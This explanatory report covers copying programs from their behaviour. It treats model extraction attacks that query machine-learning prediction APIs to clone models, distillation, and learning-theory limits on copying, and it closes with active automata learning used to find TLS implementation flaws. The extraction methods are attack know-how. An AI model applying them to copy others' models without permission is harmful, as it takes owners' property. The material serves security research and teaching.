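# Copying a program from its observed behaviour, and how model extraction attacks work

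## What it means to copy a program by observing it

Someone who can run a program but cannot read its code can often build a second program that behaves the same way. This works for many programs, from command-line tools to machine-learning models. How well it works depends on the program, on how much of its behaviour the copier gets to see, and on how close a match counts as success. When the program is a machine-learning model and its owner has not agreed to the copying, computer scientists call the practice model extraction, or model stealing. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave an early demonstration against commercial services. They sent 650 inputs to a digit-classifying model hosted by Amazon, which took 70 seconds, and from the answers built a copy that matched the original on every input they tested. (They had trained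 the "victim" themselves, in their own account.)

The same method can be tried on ordinary software. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave language models a compiled program and its user documentation, withheld the source code and internet access, and asked for new code that behaves identically. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. When the paper appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had passed every hidden test for any program. Within a week, Lieret (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had passed every test for one program.

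### A small program to copy

Suppose a program at a parcel depot reads a weight in whole kilograms, from 1 to 100, and prints "light" or "heavy". The depot's rule is that anything over 50 kg is heavy, but the programmer typed 40 instead of 50, so the program prints "heavy" from 41 kg upwards.

This program is the target. The person or system trying to reproduce its behaviour is the learner, and what the learner builds is the copy. The copy may work quite differently inside, since a table of 100 stored answers would do as well as a single comparison with 40. Each weight the learner types in to record the answer is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries that the learner's resources or the owner's rules allow. For larger programs, an answer includes more than printed text. Yang and colleagues also compared exit codes (the numbers programs return when they stop) and changes to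 files.

A learner has black-box access when they can run the target and see its outputs but cannot see its code or, in the case of a model, its parameters. Yang and colleagues let their language models execute each program's file but not read it, which ruled out decompiling tools such as Ghidra. A learner with black-box access usually still has some information about the target. The language models had the manual and the help text, which list the available commands, and someone attacking a commercial model may well know what type of model it is.

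It also matters who picks the inputs. In passive observation, the learner sees only input-output pairs that someone else chose. Standing beside the conveyor belt, the learner might see parcels of 3, 12 and 30 kg, all classed as light, then 72 and 85 kg, both heavy. If there is a single cut-off, it lies between 30 and 72 kg, and the learner cannot narrow that range until a parcel in the gap turns up. A learner who chooses the queries can ask about 50 (heavy), 25 (light), 37 (light), 43 (heavy), 40 (light) and 41 (heavy), and has the exact cut-off after six. Halving the remaining range in this way never takes more than seven queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the general version as an optimisation problem: given a budget of *B* queries, find the set of at most *B* inputs whose answers carry the most information about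 the target.

Those six answers are enough to copy the program only because the learner assumed a single cut-off. If a stray line made the program print "light" at 77 kg, all six queries would miss it, and the learner could be sure of catching it only by trying all 100 weights. Most real programs accept far too many inputs to try them all. The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of a program that responds to a secret string that its documentation never mentions and no sensible tester would try.

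### When the target is a learned model

A programmer wrote the number 40 into the depot's program, but nobody writes such a rule into a learned model. A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the procedure that fits them to examples. A learned parcel sorter might give "light" a fixed score of 0 and "heavy" a score of *w* × weight + *b*, where *w* and *b* are its parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's answers with the labels on example parcels, and repeatedly adjusts both numbers to reduce the error. Suppose the examples come from the old program's records and training ends at *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −20.25. The score for "heavy" passes 0 at 40.5 kg, so the model, like the old program, answers "heavy" from 41 kg. This copy of the old program is what the extraction literature calls a substitute model, a learned model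 trained on the target's answers.

The raw scores are the model's logits. To turn them into probabilities a classifier usually applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

At 41 kg the two logits are 0 and 0.25, which gives "heavy" a probability of 56%. At 45 kg they are 0 and 2.25, which gives it 90%. A learner with hard-label access sees only the final choice, which is "heavy" for both parcels. A learner who sees the probabilities can tell that 41 kg is close to the border and 45 kg is further past it. Neural networks work the same way but have far more parameters, arranged in layers. A language model produces one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

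Companies that sell access to a model often keep it on their own servers and let customers query it through a prediction API, a web interface that accepts an input and returns the model's answer. Such an interface is designed to give only black-box access. Among the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined, those of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML (a smaller machine-learning company) all returned probabilities or similar confidence values with the label. Queries were also cheap. Google let model owners charge other users for queries, at a minimum of 50 US cents per 1,000, so 10,000 queries could cost as little as five dollars.

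Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out to compress a large model, or the averaged predictions of several, into a model small enough to serve many users. They wrote that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a model of another shape could hold the same knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, the probabilities of the wrong answers are useful too. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the probability of its being a carrot, and a small model can learn from the difference. To make such differences easier to learn, Hinton and colleagues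 divided the logits by a number they called the temperature before applying softmax, which spreads the probabilities more evenly.

Their test on handwritten digits shows how much one network can learn from another's outputs. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then repeated the transfer without any images of a 3. The small network still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after the researchers raised a single parameter, its bias towards the answer "3". They chose the size of that correction by looking at test performance, so the higher figure is somewhat flattering.

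Hinton and colleagues distilled their own models. Applying the same training procedure to someone else's model without permission is a form of model extraction.

### Three standards of success

How good a copy is depends on what it has to match. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines three goals for extraction attacks, and these definitions also apply to ordinary programs.

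- Functional equivalence: target and copy give the same output on every possible input. In symbols, with *O* for the target and *Ô* for the copy, *Ô*(*x*) = *O*(*x*) for all *x*.
- Fidelity: the share of inputs, in a sample from a stated distribution, on which the copy agrees with the target, including where the target is wrong.
- Task accuracy: the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer, whatever the target says.

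The depot's program gives the right answer for 90 of its 100 possible inputs and the wrong answer for those from 41 to 50 kg. Suppose the learner who made six well-chosen queries builds copy A, with the cut-off at 40. The bystander at the conveyor belt knows only that the cut-off lies between 30 and 72, so guesses 60 and builds copy B with that cut-off.

| Weight | Correct answer | Target | Copy A | Copy B |
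|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 kg | light | light | light | light |
| 41–50 kg | light | heavy | heavy | light |
| 51–60 kg | heavy | heavy | heavy | light |
| 61–100 kg | heavy | heavy | heavy | heavy |
| Task accuracy | | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fidelity to the target | | | 100% | 80% |

Copy A repeats all ten of the target's errors. Copy B gets those ten inputs right but makes errors on ten others, so it disagrees with the target on 20 inputs. The two copies are equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

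The fidelity figures hold for a sample in which every weight is equally likely. If nearly all the depot's parcels weigh less than 30 kg, copy B will agree with the target on almost every parcel, and its fidelity there will be close to 100%. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of inputs used to measure it. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues reported two figures, one for inputs resembling the training data and one for inputs picked uniformly from all possible inputs.

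Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the target makes mistakes, as Jagielski and colleagues note, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the mistakes that an accurate one avoids. In *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021) trained a neural network to imitate llvm-mca, a simulator of about 10,000 lines that predicts how many clock cycles a processor will need for a snippet of machine code. Since the output is a number, they measured average percentage error rather than the share of matching answers. The network's predictions were fairly close to the simulator's, differing by 9.1%. Both were less accurate against timings on a real processor, where the simulator was off by 25.0% and the network by 27.1%. In another experiment, they took a network that had learned to imitate the simulator and trained it further on real timings. Its error in predicting those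 timings fell to as little as half the simulator's, though it presumably became a less faithful copy.

High fidelity is not guaranteed even when the attacker knows how the target was trained. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the target's training data and its hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure), yet the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity. Functional equivalence is a much stricter standard and is also hard to confirm by testing. Yang and colleagues ran a median of 770 tests per copied program, and they acknowledge that any finite set of tests covers less than the program's full behaviour.

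An even stricter goal would be to copy the target's exact parameters, but for many neural networks this cannot be done from behaviour alone. In a common type of network, doubling the parameters that feed into a neuron and halving those that carry its signal onward leaves every output unchanged, so no query can distinguish the two versions. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat functional equivalence as the hardest goal achievable using only inputs and outputs.

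### Behavioural cloning, stolen weights and training data

"Behavioural cloning" has two meanings. In robotics and machine learning, it means supervised learning from a demonstrator's actions. For example, a network trained on a car's camera images and the human driver's steering learns to steer as the driver did. Applied to software, it means building a program that reproduces another program's observable behaviour, as in the ProgramBench task. This report uses the software meaning and calls it "behavioural cloning of software".

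Model extraction means using a learned model's answers to obtain a working copy of it, or some of its parameters, without permission. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, describes only attacks that train a clone on the answers, such as thousands of input-output pairs from a language model whose API has no rate limit. The wider definition is more useful because it also covers attacks like those of Tramèr and colleagues, who calculated the exact parameters of some of their targets.

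An intruder who breaks into a company's servers and downloads the file of the target's parameters (its weights) has stolen the target itself rather than copied it from its behaviour. The stolen program gives the same output as the original for every input, and a cap on queries would not have prevented the theft, because the intruder never needed to send a query.

Recovering training data is a different aim from copying a model. Someone who wants the patient records behind a medical model may have no use for a working copy of it. The two aims can overlap, though. Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, store some of their training examples as part of the model, and when Tramèr and colleagues extracted models of this kind, they also recovered significant information about individual examples. Zhao and colleagues define model extraction more broadly and count reconstructing training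 data among its goals. Their survey also covers attacks that measure a processor's power consumption or timing, where the learner uses physical traces of the computation as well as the answers.

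## What observation can and cannot establish

The learner at the parcel depot could stop after six queries only by assuming that the program had a single cut-off. Every learner needs some assumption of this kind, as the American mathematician Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). The paper is about what an experimenter can work out about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. Moore's machines have a finite number of states, where a state is everything the machine remembers at a given moment. At each step the machine takes an input, gives an output and moves to its next state.

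Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine behaves differently but would have produced the same results. Suppose the learner runs the depot's program on 1,000 parcels and writes down every answer. A different program could count parcels, match the original for the first 1,000, and print "light" for every parcel after that, so the learner could not tell from those answers which of the two programs produced them.

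But the rival needs about 1,000 states to count that far, so a learner who knows that the target has at most 50 can rule it out. In general, if two machines with at most *n* states each ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs, fed to both from the start, makes their outputs differ. The proof starts by pooling the states of both machines, at most 2*n* in total, and grouping together those that no single input can tell apart. It then regroups them using sequences of two inputs, then three, and so on. Once a step splits no group, no later step will, so every step before that adds at least one group. Since 2*n* states can form at most 2*n* groups, the splitting is over by length 2*n* − 1.

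A bound on the number of states therefore makes functional equivalence provable by experiment. If a target has at most ten states, accepts two possible inputs and can be restarted at will, the learner can try all 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs and will then know its behaviour completely. (The L* algorithm, the subject of the next section, gets by with far fewer queries.)

### Getting it right eventually

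Without such a bound, a learner might still arrive at the right program eventually. E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper, *Language identification in the limit*, made this idea precise. A "language" here is a set of strings, so any program that accepts some strings and rejects the rest defines one. The learner receives an endless stream of data and makes a guess after each item. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

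Gold compared two kinds of stream. A text lists only the strings that belong to the language, in any order and with repeats allowed. A complete presentation lists every possible string and labels each as in or out of the language. The table shows which classes of languages a computable learner can identify, meaning that a single learner succeeds on every language in the class.

| Class of languages | From a text | From a complete presentation |
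|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | yes | yes |
| Regular (a finite-state machine can recognise them) | no | yes |
| Context-free (for example, correctly nested brackets) | no | yes |
| Context-sensitive | no | yes |
| Primitive recursive (a program can check membership using only loops whose length is fixed before they start) | no | yes |
| Recursive (some program always gives the right yes or no) | no | no |
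| Recursively enumerable (some program can list the members) | no | no |

An adversary can force the failures in the middle column by choosing when to show each new string. Suppose the strings consist only of the letter *a*, and the learner must be able to identify every finite set of them as well as the infinite set of all of them. The adversary shows *a* repeatedly until the learner guesses that the language contains only *a*. The learner must make that guess at some point, or it would fail when the guess is true. The adversary then adds *aa* and repeats both strings until the learner guesses exactly those two, adds *aaa*, and so on. Every string of *a*'s eventually appears, so the sequence is a valid text for the infinite language, but the learner never settles on a guess. The same argument applies to any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

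This result became famous in linguistics because children seldom hear sentences labelled as ungrammatical. As Johnson (2004) describes, it is often treated as a mathematical version of the argument that some knowledge of language must be innate. A copier who can run the target program has an advantage over the child, because they can submit a doubtful string and see whether the program rejects it.

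With labels of both kinds, the learner can list all the candidate programs in a fixed order and always guess the first one that fits the data so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of a correct one eventually mislabels a string, and the learner discards it. The method needs a list of programs that always finish. An algorithm can produce such a list for the primitive recursive languages but not for the class of all recursive languages, and Gold proved that no other computable learner can learn that whole class either. This limit matters little in practice, because nearly every program anyone would want to copy finishes within a predictable time.

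Under identification in the limit, the learner never finds out that it has succeeded. Gold also defined a stricter standard, finite identification, in which the learner has to announce after a finite number of steps that its guess is correct. This is much harder because, as Moore's rival program shows, the next answer may contradict the current guess however many earlier answers agreed with it.

### A branch that testing will not find

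Consider a program that reads a 64-bit number and prints 0, except for one secret number, for which it prints 1. There are 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19. A learner who sends a million different random queries finds the secret number with a probability of

$$\frac{10^6}{2^{64}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-14},$$

or about 5 in 10^14. At a billion queries a second, trying every input would take about 585 years. Clever choice of queries does not help here, because each 0 eliminates one candidate and gives no information about the others. At the depot, by contrast, one answer could eliminate half of the possible cut-offs.

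This program is small by Moore's measure. If it reads its input one bit at a time, it needs only about 65 states to keep track of how much of the secret number has matched so far. Knowing the number of states in advance guarantees that a finite experiment could determine what the program does, but the experiment would still have to cover about 2^64 sequences. The program with an undocumented secret string, from the forum debate over ProgramBench, poses the same problem.

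Still, a copy that always prints 0 is right on all inputs but one. It may be as good as the original for ordinary inputs, but it is useless to someone who needs to know whether the original contains a back door.

### Settling for approximate agreement

If a copier accepts a small rate of disagreement, testing becomes much more informative. Let *ε* be the largest rate of disagreement the copier will accept, measured on inputs from a stated distribution, and let *δ* be the acceptable risk of being misled. Suppose the copy is in fact worse than this, so that it disagrees with the target on more than a fraction *ε* of inputs. The chance that one random test misses the problem is then less than 1 − *ε*. For *m* independent tests, the chance that all of them come out clean is less than

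$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

To make this no larger than *δ*, the copier needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Establishing 99.9% agreement at 95% confidence (*ε* = 0.001, *δ* = 0.05) takes 2,996 tests without a mismatch. The formula does not include the program's size, so a table of 100 weights and a database engine need the same number of tests, as long as the tests are independent random draws from the distribution that matters and the copier did not use them to build or repair the copy. If the 770 or so tests for a typical ProgramBench program met these conditions, passing all of them would rule out a disagreement rate above roughly 0.4% with 95% confidence.

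This bound is for checking one finished copy. A learner usually has to choose among many candidates, and with enough of them, a bad one may fit the data by luck. Let *H* be the set of candidate programs and |*H*| their number, and assume that at least one of them behaves exactly like the target. The learner collects *m* random examples and picks any candidate that fits them all. A particular bad candidate survives with probability at most *e*^(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |*H*| times as large. Setting this to *δ* and solving for *m* gives

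$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of |*H*|, so the number of candidates can be enormous. For the 2^1000 programs that fit in 1,000 bits, about 69,600 examples are enough for 1% error at 95% confidence. Each additional bit of program length adds only about 69 more, so a program of 10 kilobytes would need around 5.5 million, which is manageable if the program answers in a millisecond. These figures are upper limits, and a learner who chooses the inputs may need far fewer. The depot's program has 101 possible cut-offs, and the formula gives about 760 random examples for 99% agreement, but seven chosen queries are enough to identify the cut-off exactly.

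The formula gives no method for finding a candidate that fits. Checking 2^1000 programs one by one is infeasible, since that number has 302 digits. Computer scientists therefore also limit the learner's running time. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses a model in which a class of programs is efficiently learnable if some algorithm, for any target in the class and any distribution of inputs, produces a copy with error below *ε* with probability above 1 − *δ*. The algorithm's running time may grow only polynomially with 1/*ε*, 1/*δ* and the size of the problem. In the model's name, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, "probably" refers to *δ* and "approximately" refers to *ε*.

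At the depot, halving the range makes the search trivial. One might hope that every short, fast program has similar structure that a clever enough algorithm could exploit.

### Programs that no efficient learner can copy

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986) that observing a program's replies is almost certainly not always enough to predict new ones. The paper opens with a challenge from Alan Turing, who had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The paper describes how to build programs that withstand this challenge, assuming that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

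The assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, but much of modern cryptography would fail if none were. Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, *G*, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string.

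The construction needs a generator that turns *k* bits into 2*k* bits. Write *G*₀(*s*) for the left half of its output on *s* and *G*₁(*s*) for the right half. The program's only secret is a random key *x* of *k* bits. To compute the output for an input *y*, the program starts from *x* and reads *y* one bit at a time. At each 0 it replaces the current string with *G*₀ of it, and at each 1 with *G*₁ of it. With *k* = 3 and the input 101, the output is

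$$f_x(101) = G_1(G_0(G_1(x))).$$

One can picture a binary tree with the key at the root and an output at each of the 2^*k* leaves. The program computes any leaf in *k* steps without building the rest of the tree. The function it computes is called a pseudorandom function.

Goldreich and colleagues then test whether a learner can recognise the function's output. The learner may query the function on any inputs, up to a polynomial number, and can base each query on the earlier answers. It then picks a new input and is shown two strings in random order, the function's output on that input and a random string. No efficient learner can identify the real output with a probability noticeably above one half. Predicting the output would be even harder than recognising it.

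The proof compares the real tree with a series of altered trees. In the first altered tree, the two strings just below the root are truly random instead of outputs of *G*. In the next, the four strings on the level below are random, and so on, until every leaf in the last tree is an independent random string. No learner can do better than chance on that last tree, because the leaves it has seen carry no information about a new one. If a learner did noticeably better on the real tree, its success rate would have to drop noticeably between some two neighbouring trees. Those trees differ only in whether one level holds outputs of *G* or truly random strings, so the learner could be used to tell the two apart, which by assumption no efficient test can do.

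The obstacle is computing time, not a lack of data. If the key has 128 bits, there are 2^128 candidate functions, and by the formula above about 9,200 random examples would be enough to identify one to within 1% error. A learner with unlimited computing time could do this by trying every key, but an efficient learner has no feasible way to use the same examples. This makes a pseudorandom function much harder to copy than the program with the secret number. The obvious copy of that program is wrong on one input in 2^64, while any copy of a pseudorandom function built from queries in reasonable time will be wrong on almost every input the learner did not query.

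These functions are also used in practice. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, mention message authentication, in which a sender attaches a short code to a message to prove who sent it. A copier who could learn the function from past codes could forge new ones.

### How simple can a hard target be?

A pseudorandom function may need a fairly elaborate program. Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest kinds of target that are still hard to learn, and found them by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a function *f* that anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps secret the information that lets her reverse it. Eve, the eavesdropper, can pick any message *x* and compute *f*(*x*), so she can produce as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes, each an example of Alice's decryption function. If Eve could learn that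 function from examples, she could read Alice's mail. Yet the function is compact, because Alice's own computer runs it.

Kearns and Valiant then simplified the decryption step until very limited kinds of program could complete it. They proved that anyone with an efficient learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata (machines with a finite number of states, like Moore's) or constant-depth threshold circuits, which resemble simplified neural networks, could break RSA encryption. This holds even if the learner predicts only slightly better than chance.

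The result also holds whatever form the copy takes. Earlier results had often shown only that a learner could not produce a copy in the same form as the target. For at least one class of short logical formulae, the difficulty disappeared when the learner could write its answer in another form. Since a copier can use any form, only hardness results that cover every form are a real obstacle.

The learner in these proofs receives random examples and cannot choose its own queries. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) studied what changes when it can. Under the assumptions about cryptography, finite automata are hard to learn from random examples, but an efficient algorithm can learn them if it may choose queries. The same is true of Boolean formulae in which each variable occurs only once. Formulae in which each variable may occur up to three times remain hard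 to learn even with chosen queries, as do general Boolean formulae, constant-depth threshold circuits and finite unions of finite automata.

To prove this, Angluin and Kharitonov needed stronger encryption, because a learner who can query a decryption function is like an attacker who can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted before trying to read a new one. Moni Naor and Moti Yung had recently designed an encryption system that withstands such attacks. Any class of programs that can express the system's decryption function is therefore hard to learn, even with queries.

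These results show that, for whole classes of formulae or circuits, every efficient learner fails on some members, and the hard examples they give have a cryptographic secret built in. They do not show that a typical command-line tool or trained image classifier is hard to copy. Even cryptographic software is often easy to reproduce if it has no secret key and its documentation names a published algorithm, because the copier can implement the algorithm from its specification rather than infer it from the outputs.

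### What hiding the code can protect

Software companies often scramble their code so that people who have the program cannot understand it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) examined how much protection this could give in principle. An obfuscator takes a program and produces another with the same behaviour but unreadable code. The ideal is a "virtual black box", where someone holding the scrambled code can efficiently work out only what they could also work out from black-box access.

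Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program's code reveal no more than running the program does. Their counterexample uses a hidden branch. Program *C* prints a secret string *β* when its input is a secret string *α*, and prints 0 otherwise. Program *D* takes another program's code as input, runs it on *α*, and prints 1 if the result is *β* and 0 otherwise. A learner who can only run the two programs will almost certainly see only zeros, and cannot tell *C* from a program that always prints 0. Someone who has the code of *C*, even after obfuscation, can feed it to *D* and get a 1. Barak and colleagues combined *C* and *D* into a single program that no obfuscator can protect in this sense.

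A counterexample to virtual black-box obfuscation must be hard to learn from queries. If an efficient learner can build an exact copy of a program by querying it, anyone with black-box access can already produce working code for it, so releasing that code reveals nothing more. A company that keeps its program on its own server and returns only the answers already has the protection that an ideal obfuscator would provide, but neither method protects what queries reveal.

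## Recovering a program's states by asking it questions

Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns finite automata efficiently by choosing its own queries. Computer scientists call the field that grew out of it "active" automata learning because the learner picks the inputs. Researchers have since used L* and its successors to find security flaws in the software that encrypts web traffic, and to check that new software for hospital equipment behaves like the old.

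### A lock with three states

For example, an electronic lock might have two buttons, *a* and *b*. After each press, it outputs 1 (open) if the last three presses were *a*, *a*, *b*, and 0 otherwise. It needs three states to track how much of the code the latest presses have completed.

| State | Press *a* | Press *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *q*₀: no progress | output 0, go to *q*₁ | output 0, stay in *q*₀ |
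| *q*₁: one *a* | output 0, go to *q*₂ | output 0, go to *q*₀ |
| *q*₂: two or more *a*'s in a row | output 0, stay in *q*₂ | output 1, go to *q*₀ |

This kind of description is called a Mealy machine. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and two functions. For a state *q* and an input *i*, *λ*(*q*, *i*) is the output and *δ*(*q*, *i*) is the next state.

The learner knows there are two buttons but cannot see the states. L* lets it ask two kinds of question. In an output query, it resets the lock, presses a sequence of buttons and records the outputs. In an equivalence query, it shows a teacher a complete Mealy machine, its hypothesis, and asks whether it behaves exactly like the target. The teacher says yes or supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the two give different outputs.

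### Filling in the table

L* keeps its results in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of presses that brings the lock into some state, and each column for a sequence to press next. Each cell holds the lock's last output after both sequences. If two rows differ in any column, their sequences must lead to different states, because the same further presses gave different outputs.

The upper rows are the sequences the learner currently uses to represent states. The lower rows extend each upper row by one press, to find out where that press leads. At the start, the only upper row is the empty sequence *ε*.

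| Presses so far | then *a* | then *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *ε* (upper) | 0 | 0 |
| *a* (lower) | 0 | 0 |
| *b* (lower) | 0 | 0 |

Before building a hypothesis, the learner checks that the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every lower row matches some upper row, so that every press leads to a known state. It is consistent if any two upper rows that match still match after the same extra press. Here all the rows are identical, so both conditions hold, and the hypothesis has a single state and always outputs 0.

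The teacher rejects it with the counterexample *aab*, for which the lock outputs 0, 0, 1. L* adds *aab* and its beginnings, *a* and *aa*, to the upper rows and fills in the new cells. The row for *aa* is now 0, 1, since pressing *b* after *aa* opens the lock. The rows for *ε* and *a* are both still 0, 0, so the learner would treat them as one state. But adding *a* to each gives *a* and *aa*, whose rows differ in column *b*, so the table is inconsistent. To repair it, the learner puts the extra *a* before *b* and adds the result, *ab*, as a new column.

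| Presses so far | then *a* | then *b* | then *ab* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* (upper) | 0 | 0 | 0 | *q*₀ |
| *a* (upper) | 0 | 0 | 1 | *q*₁ |
| *aa* (upper) | 0 | 1 | 1 | *q*₂ |
| *aab* (upper) | 0 | 0 | 0 | *q*₀ |
| *b* (lower) | 0 | 0 | 0 | *q*₀ |
| *ab* (lower) | 0 | 0 | 0 | *q*₀ |
| *aaa* (lower) | 0 | 1 | 1 | *q*₂ |
| *aaba* (lower) | 0 | 0 | 1 | *q*₁ |
| *aabb* (lower) | 0 | 0 | 0 | *q*₀ |

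With the new column, the table has three different rows, which represent three states. It is closed and consistent, so the learner can read the whole machine from it. For example, pressing *b* after *a* leads to the row for *ab*, which matches the row for *ε*, so the lock is back in *q*₀. The teacher accepts this hypothesis. Filling the 27 cells took only 23 different sequences, because some cells share a sequence.

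### How many queries it takes

Different rows belong to different states, so a target with *n* states can produce at most *n* different rows. The learner starts with one state and each counterexample leads to at least one more, so it needs at most *n* − 1 counterexamples. For a fixed set of inputs, the table grows to a size of at most order *m*²*n*² + *mn*³, where *m* is the number of inputs in the longest counterexample (D'Souza, 2020, *Model Learning*). That is polynomial, but a long counterexample adds many redundant rows.

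Rivest and Schapire later found that adding one well-chosen ending of the counterexample as a column is enough. A binary search finds it in about log *m* queries. For the lock, that ending is again *ab*, and the final table has 21 cells instead of 27.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, an algorithm that replaces the table with a single tree of all observations, which branches with each input. Two points in the tree are "apart" if the same further inputs gave different outputs, which proves that they are different states. For instance, the inputs *ab* give 0, 0 from the lock's starting state but 0, 1 after one *a*. When L# reaches a point that could still be either of two known states, it sends a sequence on which those two differ, and the output must rule out at least one of them.

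This explains the query bound. With *k* inputs there are *kn* transitions, and identifying the state at the end of each takes at most about *n* queries. Adding the binary searches gives a total of order

$$kn^2 + n \log m.$$

L# matches the best earlier algorithms on this measure. In experiments on models with up to 66 states, it needed only between *kn* and 4*kn* output queries, or one to four per transition.

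For a target with ten states and two inputs, the proof shows that L# takes at most 264 steps, most of which send at most one output query, while exhaustive testing takes 524,288 queries. This comparison understates the work L# needs, because it assumes that somebody answers the equivalence queries.

### Testing in place of a teacher

A learner can run a real program on one input sequence after another (output queries), but it can't use the program to check directly whether a hypothesis is right (an equivalence query). Anyone who could answer that would already have a complete description of the program. Yet the learner needs both kinds of query. By Moore's theorem, output queries alone can never establish that a hypothesis is right, and Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no algorithm can identify finite automata in polynomial time from equivalence queries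 alone.

In practice, learners replace the teacher with conformance testing. They build a set of test sequences from the hypothesis and run them on the target. Any mismatch is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

If the target passes every test, how much that proves depends on an assumption about the target's size. Chow and Vasilevskii's W-method produces a finite set of tests, and a target that passes them all and has no more states than the hypothesis is equivalent to it. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) notes that the number of tests is only polynomial. But a hypothesis is usually wrong because the target has states that the learner has not found yet, so the tests must allow for some number *e* of extra states.

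Each test has the form *p* · *x* · *w*, where *p* brings the target to a state that the hypothesis contains, *x* is any sequence of up to *e* + 1 inputs, and *w* is an ending that shows which state the target has reached. The tests must cover every possible *x*, because an undiscovered state may be reachable by only one of them. With *k* inputs there are *k*^(*e*+1) sequences of the full length, so each extra state multiplies the number of tests by about *k*.

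The lock's one-state hypothesis shows why *e* matters. If the learner allows for one extra state, it tries *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, sees only zeros and accepts a wrong copy. If it allows for two, it tries all eight sequences of three presses, including *aab*. For a keypad with ten digits and a six-digit code, it would have to try a million sequences. With eight inputs, the learner has to try 512 full-length middle parts from each state if it allows for two extra states, and about 8.6 billion if it allows for ten.

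Testing is usually the limiting step. Vaandrager and colleagues cite a study of 202 software components at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, in which researchers learned models of 134 within the time allowed and identified conformance testing as the bottleneck. Many learners therefore run a random selection of long tests, as Vaandrager and colleagues did in their own experiments, and give up the guarantee.

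### Flaws in encryption software

Browsers and servers use a protocol called TLS to set up encrypted connections. They first exchange "handshake" messages to agree on keys. Each side then sends a ChangeCipherSpec message to signal that it will encrypt from now on, and a Finished message containing a check on all the earlier handshake messages. Software that accepts these messages in the wrong order may be insecure even if its cryptography is sound.

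To look for such errors, de Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, learned the state machines of nine TLS implementations. They used LearnLib, a software library with a modified version of L*, and wrote a program that turned eight abstract inputs, such as "Finished", into real network packets. Their conformance tests allowed for two extra states. The server models had between 6 and 16 states, and each took between six minutes and just over eight hours to learn. They then examined the models by hand for superfluous states and unexpected routes to the exchange of data, and found new flaws in three implementations.

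- GnuTLS 3.3.8 had 12 states. A heartbeat message, which normally just keeps a connection alive, moved the server into a duplicate set of states if it arrived during the handshake. The message erased the record of earlier handshake messages that the server needed for the final check. If both sides erased their records at the same moment, the handshake would succeed without protecting those messages from tampering, although an attacker might find this hard to arrange. The developers fixed the fault, and the model of version 3.3.12 had only seven states.
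- Java's TLS library had a second route to the exchange of data, in which the client never sent ChangeCipherSpec. The server encrypted its own data but accepted unencrypted data from the client. Another research group found the same flaw independently, and Oracle released a fix in January 2015.
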